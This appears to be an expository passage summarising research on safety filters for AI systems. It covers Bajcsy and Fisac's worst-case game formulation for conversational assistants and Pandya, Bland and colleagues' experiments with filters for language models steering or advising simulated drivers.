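Bajcsy and Fisac propose extending the worst-case safety game to AI systems that talk to people. The system's action is a reply, and the user's action is whatever they do next, such as asking another question or buying something. The state is the system's internal representation of the conversation and its context. Failure means violating one of the user's critical needs, for example through injury or financial ruin. The system chooses replies that stay as far as possible from failure, while a virtual adversary chooses the most harmful user responses permitted.

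In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. "Take a bowl" sounds harmless, but the child may pick a metal one and put it in the microwave. A filter that looks several steps ahead would have the chatbot specify a microwave-safe bowl. Checking each reply on its own could miss the danger, because the harm depends on what the child does later.

Bajcsy and Fisac choose the worst-case assumption because the system can't be sure what a user knows or intends. They also argue that this assumption gives weight to unusual users, whom a model of typical behaviour might neglect. The filter treats all plausible responses alike, so it doesn't need a prediction of which is most likely. They think this makes the filter harder to misuse for manipulation.

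It is hard to decide which user actions the model should allow for. Engines and brakes limit what a driver can do, but nothing comparable limits someone who has just read a piece of advice. If the model allows for everything a person could do, the user could hurt themselves after any reply, or after no reply, and the system would have no safe state to start from.

Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that a designer might exclude reckless behaviour, such as knowingly taking a harmful action, from the human actions a system guards against. The system would still guard against a child putting metal in a microwave without knowing the danger. But it would have to estimate what the child knows, and if it wrongly inferred that the child knew the danger, it would stop guarding against that mistake. They also suggest using language models to generate possible human responses, though this could still miss rare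 ones.

Their theorem also doesn't cover harm that the system fails to recognize, because it guarantees only that the system won't enter a state that the system classifies as failure. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances in the foreseeable future, and acknowledge that these leave room for very rare disasters.

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built working filters for language models without assuming an adversary. Their filter learns from the outcomes of simulated interactions. When a language model steered a simulated car, they found that blocking its dangerous commands was not enough. Refusing has its own δ, as yielding does, because a moving car still needs steering.

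In another test, the language model could only advise a driver, played by a second language model. The filter reduced the failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 percent. With a driver who listened only to advice that seemed urgent, the rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 percent, even though the researchers had given the filter the correct steering action to recommend. An adviser can prevent a crash only if the driver responds, so it can't protect a worst-case driver who ignores every warning. The designer has to rely on a model of how people respond to advice or let the system brake the car itself.
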